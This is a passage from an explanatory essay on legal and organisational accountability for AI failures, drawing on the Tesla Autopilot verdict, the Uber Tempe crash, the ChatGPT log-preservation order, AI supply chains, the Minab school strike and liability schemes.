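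The recovered data helped both sides. It confirmed that McGee had been pressing the accelerator and had not braked in time. But the victims' experts also used it to argue that Autopilot was still steering, that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, and that the car had not prompted McGee to take over. Without the recovered data, the jury would have known much more about the driver's mistake than about the car's behaviour, and McGee would have been the obvious person to blame. The dispute over the missing data also gave the victims' lawyers a reason to tell jurors not to trust Tesla.

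On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla liable for a defective design and for failing to warn users adequately. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla had to pay $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

| Part of the award | Amount |
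|---|---|
| Total compensation, as assessed by the jury | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | about $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla must pay | about $243 million |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of compensation, so each percentage point of responsibility was worth $1.29 million. No formula produced the figure of 33%, and the jurors did not have to explain it. The data could not have shown whether 25% or 50% would have been fairer. The much larger punitive award, which is meant to punish a defendant and deter others, did not depend on the split in the same way.

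Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site. Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, partly because jurors had heard Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

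In July 2026, several groups filed arguments supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and argues that nothing in Tesla's conduct deserves punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to requiring carmakers to fit features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. The court had apparently not ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

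The foundation's argument about the driver is weaker than it sounds. A jury can reasonably find that one party contributed less to a crash but behaved worse. The split of fault compares contributions to this accident, while punishment depends on what a company knew and chose to do across all its cars. The Chamber's objection conflicts with the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs without radios. Florida product liability law follows its own rules, though, so the appeal judges may see it differently.

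### What happens when the record is missing

Tesla's data survived, so the court did not have to decide what to presume from missing data. In American federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic data. If data is lost because the party failed to take those steps, and it cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge may also tell jurors to assume that the lost data was unfavourable to that party, but only if the party intended to keep it from its opponent.

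The European rule is stricter because a company that withholds evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective, whatever its motive. Tesla's explanation that it had made an honest mistake would not have prevented this presumption if it had failed to produce the file after a court order. The American rule is more lenient towards companies with disorganised records and requires claimants to prove someone's state of mind. The European approach seems better suited to AI systems because only the company can organise its records properly, but it depends on judges keeping disclosure orders reasonable.

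### The order to keep ChatGPT's conversations

A court trying to protect evidence can also make a company keep far too much data. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles for users, and worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. OpenAI normally removed temporary chats, and chats that users had deleted, from its systems within 30 days.

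On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, until further notice. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and those that privacy laws might have required OpenAI to delete. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. A user who tried to join the case argued that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but Wang rejected this because it only required a company to keep data for a lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

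OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement, but it still had to keep what it had already stored for the case. In November, Wang ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing details that could identify users. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Wang considered removing those details and imposing a confidentiality order enough protection, and Stein agreed in January 2026.

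A person who describes a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may be easy to recognise even after names are removed. The order also affected millions of people who had no part in the dispute and had reason to believe their deleted chats were gone. But a newspaper can't know in advance which conversations contain its articles, and if OpenAI had continued to delete chats every month, no later order could have recovered them.

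How much evidence a court needs to preserve depends on what the claimant has to prove. The self-employed builder needs only the record of his own conversation, so a court could protect it with a narrow order if he complains before the bank deletes it. To show that the chatbot gives bad advice to self-employed people in general, his lawyer would need thousands of other customers' conversations. A random sample would usually be enough, and the bank could set one aside before deleting the rest. In Europe, the AI Office will also have to decide how much to preserve. For AI systems it supervises directly, the amended AI Act lets it order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance.

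## What can records not settle when many organisations share the work?

An order to retain documents usually binds one company, but several companies may each hold part of the evidence about an AI failure. Suppose the bank got its mortgage agent through an AI supply chain, in which separate organisations provide the data, the model and the finished product.

| Who | What they did | What they can see | What they can't see |
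|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Labelled bank statements, entering the latest month's deposits as "monthly income" | Its instructions and its labels | Which products use the labels |
| Model provider | Wrote those instructions and trained a general model on the labels and much else | Its training data and tests | How lenders use the model |
| Adapter | Tuned the model for lenders and sells it as a mortgage agent | Its own tests and the model's answers | The model's training data and the bank's customers |
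| Deployer (the bank) | Connected the agent to its loan applications | Applications and recommendations | The labels and most of the tests |
| Operator (the loan officer) | Approves or rejects recommendations | The screen and the applicant's documents | Almost everything that happened earlier |

The labelling rule works for people with steady salaries but fails for the self-employed builder. The agent treats the £6,000 he earned in April as his usual income and recommends a loan he can't afford, which the loan officer approves.

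Every company in this chain could keep a complete and accurate log showing that it did what it had promised. The data supplier followed its instructions. The model provider never advertised its model for mortgages. The adapter tested the agent on salaried applicants because its first customers lent to nobody else, and the bank relied on the adapter's test report. An investigator who combined the logs would learn that the labelling rule helped cause the bad loan, but not which company should have asked about self-employed people.

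*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know about a risk that arose earlier in the chain. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons or be unaware of it, or the risk may come from a combination of parts. The labelling rule, for example, did no damage until a lender with self-employed customers used the agent. The paper suggests allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That seems fair, but an outsider can judge these only with evidence from inside each company.

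### How far each company can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can't see the rest of its supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with. Assessing a system's risks requires knowing both how developers built it and how people will use it, and often no company in the chain knows both.

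The chain can also change from one use to the next. If one company's software detects a face in a video, it may send the image to a second company for identification, and the result may trigger an alert from a third. If it detects no face, the other two companies play no part. An investigator may therefore need a record of the data's route on that occasion, which a general diagram of the system won't show. Even general diagrams are scarce, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes documentation of the relationships between these organisations as relatively underdeveloped.

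Universities have bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. A provider like Amazon depends little on any one customer, but the customer may be unable to operate without the provider. This gives providers the power to offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim liability for what happens when people use it.

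Legal roles can make this worse. Under EU data protection law, the customer of an AI service is usually the "controller", who bears the main responsibility, and the provider is often a "processor", who is supposed to follow the customer's instructions. A small firm may be legally in charge of a system that it can neither inspect nor alter. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the EU's highest court looks at who actually had influence, whatever the contract says, but this helps only if someone sues or a regulator investigates.

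### Nissenbaum's barriers today

Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability were many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has strengthened all of them.

Responsibility is especially hard to divide when a developer doesn't state the limits of a general-purpose model and a customer uses it for something unsuitable. Both may have contributed to the harm, and it is unclear how much each should have checked.

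Programmers used to excuse failures by claiming that some bugs were inevitable. Machine learning strengthens that excuse, because a model makes errors even when everyone has worked carefully. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate. Its developers can describe any missed tumour as one of the expected errors. If accuracy falls after release, they can blame a bug, when the real reason may be that they trained the model on the wrong patients.

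They can also blame the computer by pointing out that the detector's overall error rate is within the promised range. This treats the range as a natural property of the machine, although people decided that 94% was good enough. An approval entry can weaken this excuse. If a hospital's medical director approved a 6% error rate in writing, others can ask the director to defend that decision. The director may have a good defence if doctors working alone miss more tumours.

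Better records do little about the barrier of ownership without liability, because companies that own the systems can restrict who reads the records. They cite trade secrets when they refuse independent audits. Cooper and colleagues add that manufacturers may scapegoat the user, and give Tesla's response to Autopilot accidents as an example.

Cooper and colleagues do not think the barriers are permanent. They point out that many researchers worked on ways to correct discrimination by AI systems instead of dismissing it as an unavoidable bug. They also want audits at each stage of development. In the bank's case, an auditor who looked at the labels might have noticed the rule about monthly income long before anyone built a mortgage agent.

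### Developers who place responsibility elsewhere

Whether anyone notices such a problem also depends on what developers think their job includes. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who develop AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in the chain.

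One developer of general tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. He said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another, who had built a translation demonstration from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for those parts and thought the client who deployed the system had final responsibility. At a company closer to the users, which made virtual-reality software for defence clients, the technical lead was glad that programme managers kept him out of conversations with customers.

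Some interviewees wanted to know more. One wanted his employer to tell him where people used his software and for what purpose. A user researcher knew all his current clients but expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000. Such knowledge could change what people did. One engineer examined videos of garment workers whom a client wanted to track, and saw that they worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away.

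The interviewees came partly from personal contacts and paid recruitment services, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are. But it does suggest a weakness in using audit trails to establish what people knew. A trail might correctly show that an engineer knew nothing about a harmful use and had no duty to find out. This may clear the engineer, but the managers who divided the work left nobody with that duty, and they may never have made a decision that a log could record.

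### Tempe: a precise record and one conviction

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

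| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes several times and ends as "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins, which Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms |
| 0.2 | The system begins to slow the car and sounds an alert |
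| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

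In its 2019 report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. But it also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of safety drivers and its failure to guard against their growing complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Managers could watch videos of their drivers at work but rarely did. The NTSB also found that Arizona had supervised the tests too loosely. According to The Information, a technology news site, an Uber manager emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents.

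In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She was the only person convicted, pleading guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez deserved some blame, because her job was to watch the road and video from inside the car showed her looking down repeatedly. But what she was looking at remained in dispute. A television show was streaming on her phone, but her lawyers said that she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another device. If that was true, Uber's messages had contributed to her distraction.

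The record was precise to hundredths of a second, which drew attention to the last person who could have prevented the crash. The decisions to remove the second person, switch off Volvo's braking and leave the videos unwatched came months earlier and involved more people. A prosecutor would have had to show that a particular executive or the company committed a crime. The NTSB could describe the organisation's failings without meeting that standard, but it could not punish anyone.

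### Minab: several suppliers and no published findings

In the Tempe case, investigators published their findings. The public knows far less about a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Reports of the death toll differ. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) puts it at over 170, mostly students, while IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) refers to 123 schoolchildren.

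Senior US officials have said that the military used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines data from many sources, to identify important targets and help choose weapons. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many teams were working at once and had probably prepared some targets in advance.

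Accounts of how the school became a target come from press reports. Klare notes that The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. IBTimes UK reported that an unreleased Pentagon review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French article based on reporting by Bloomberg, adds that some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

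The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

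Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Angelo's *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the military used Claude in the attack on Iran even though President Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

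If Amodei's account is accurate, Minab shows the accountability horizon at its most serious, because a model provider didn't know whether its product had contributed to the deaths of more than a hundred children. Anthropic may not have been the campaign's only model supplier. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reported that the government told a court Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, had enabled strikes on Iran, though nothing links Grok to Minab.

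Headlines that blame AI for the strike go further than these reports justify, and draw attention away from the people who let the intelligence go out of date and cut the staff. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but this does not clear the software's makers, because a targeting system can meet its specification and still be unsafe with old data. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* stresses that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is especially hard if they check it against the same outdated images.

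Investigators with full access could probably resolve much of the uncertainty.

| Open question | Record that could help answer it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maven recommend the school as a target? | Log of targets and recommendations | The military, perhaps Palantir |
| How old was the intelligence, and who had to update it? | History of the target's file, with names | The military |
| Did Claude process information about the target? | Prompts and answers, with times | Whoever ran Claude for the military |
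| Who approved the strike, and what had they seen? | Approvals, warnings and lists of who read them | The military |

Such records would not settle how to divide blame between the officer who approved the target and the leaders who set the pace and cut the staff. Devitt warns that society is likely to punish the operators of military AI while those who build and maintain it face little accountability. She draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes real accidents from "systemic collateral damage", which comes from a military's rules, procedures and training. Militaries often blame such deaths on accidents or a few bad soldiers. If the reported causes are right, the deaths in Minab were at least partly systemic.

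### Linking the records

One remedy for divided evidence is to link the companies' records. In the bank's chain, the entry for the builder's application would point to the agent's version, which would point to the model, then the dataset and finally the labelling rule. Each company could deposit hashes of its log with an outside party and disclose only the entries relevant to the case.

Sharing records across the chain would make causes much easier to find. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that without good records, each participant can plausibly blame the others, creating a "nobody's fault" environment. But suppliers would have to give up some confidentiality, and customers' data might become visible to more companies. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a company may not know whom it will have to answer to, and so may not know which records to keep. A reasonable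 minimum would be records of versions, instructions, tests and known limitations.

Europeans already have a legal right to know who received their data, but if the company they ask doesn't know, they may learn only the types of recipient. Model providers could learn more about how their models are used by asking business customers what they intend to do with them, as banks ask new clients about their money.

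### Naming an owner

Even when organisations link their records, responsibility can be divided so that nobody answers for the whole system. A named owner solves this by giving a court or regulator someone to question and staff someone to warn. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager at the time of the Tempe crash, according to the NTSB.

The owner of a whole system should usually work for the deployer, because the deployer decides whether to use it. But Porter and colleagues argue that a person's duties should be within their power, so a bank's head of lending can't be expected to find a mistake in labels she has no right to see. She could reasonably have a duty to refuse any agent whose supplier won't say which customers it tested, and to switch an agent off when warnings arrive. If the bank also requires her to meet a target for the number of loans, it has given her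 conflicting duties.

Naming one owner is somewhat inaccurate, since one person answers for what many people did. This is acceptable when answering means explaining and repairing, but unfair if the bank treats the owner's signature as proof that she alone is to blame. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that formal approvals and logs can show control on paper without supporting anyone's judgement.

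### Fixing duties by contract

The bank's contract could give the head of lending more power. It could require the adapter to announce changes to the model, list the groups the model hasn't been tested on, keep logs for several years and impose the same duties on its own suppliers. If the adapter then concealed that it had tested the model only on salaried people, the bank would have a clear claim against it.

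Contracts work well between companies of similar strength. A large bank may get the terms it asks for, but a small credit union will probably have to accept the provider's standard form, including its disclaimers. The division of responsibility then reflects bargaining power more than anyone's ability to prevent harm. The builder also has no contract with the adapter and may not know the adapter exists. Legislatures can help by making some duties compulsory and making disclaimers unenforceable against people who have been harmed.

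### Paying victims without tracing fault

*No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine categories of conditions under which accountability for AI "cannot be achieved", including gaps between organisations. That is too pessimistic about compensation, because a law can specify who pays even when nobody can tell who was at fault. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability.

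Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for those best placed to prevent a harm. It moves the cost of bad luck from victims to companies that can do something about it, and gives those companies a reason to take great care. The EU's new product liability rules take this approach to defective software, but they don't cover purely financial losses like the builder's. Strict liability may make careful companies pay for failures they couldn't have prevented, and those companies may respond by charging more or withdrawing useful products.

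Joint and several liability protects a victim when one of several wrongdoers can't pay. Suppose a missed tumour causes a patient losses of £100,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to a software company, 30% to a hospital and 20% to a model provider. The software company is bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the patient gets £50,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full £100,000 from the hospital, which can reclaim £20,000 from the model provider but bears the remaining £80,000. Some legal systems would divide the bankrupt company's share between the other two, so the hospital would pay £60,000 and the model provider £40,000. Either way, the patient recovers the full amount, and one or both of the solvent organisations pay more than their share of the fault.

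Insurance can separate payment from blame. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that crashes while driving itself pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. Unlike most injured cyclists, an insurer has the money and expertise to demand logs from a manufacturer. It can also charge careless companies higher premiums, but only if it has enough data to identify them.

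Criminal punishment should not work this way. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes some strict criminal liability for users and developers whose AI agents commit crimes, to cover cases where nobody had criminal intent. But a conviction condemns a person as well as costing them money, so it should require evidence of what that person did and knew.

Payment without fault can leave a victim's family without an explanation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. The settlement spared the family years of litigation, but it also meant Uber's executives never had to defend their decisions to a jury in that case. A compensation scheme could avoid this problem by paying promptly while a public body continues to investigate.

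Victims of war may not get prompt payment. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Some of their families sued the United States and the makers of the ship's computerised Aegis air defence system. A US appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992, largely because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. The court extended that protection to the manufacturers. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. No court decided whether the crew, the Navy or the makers of Aegis were at fault.
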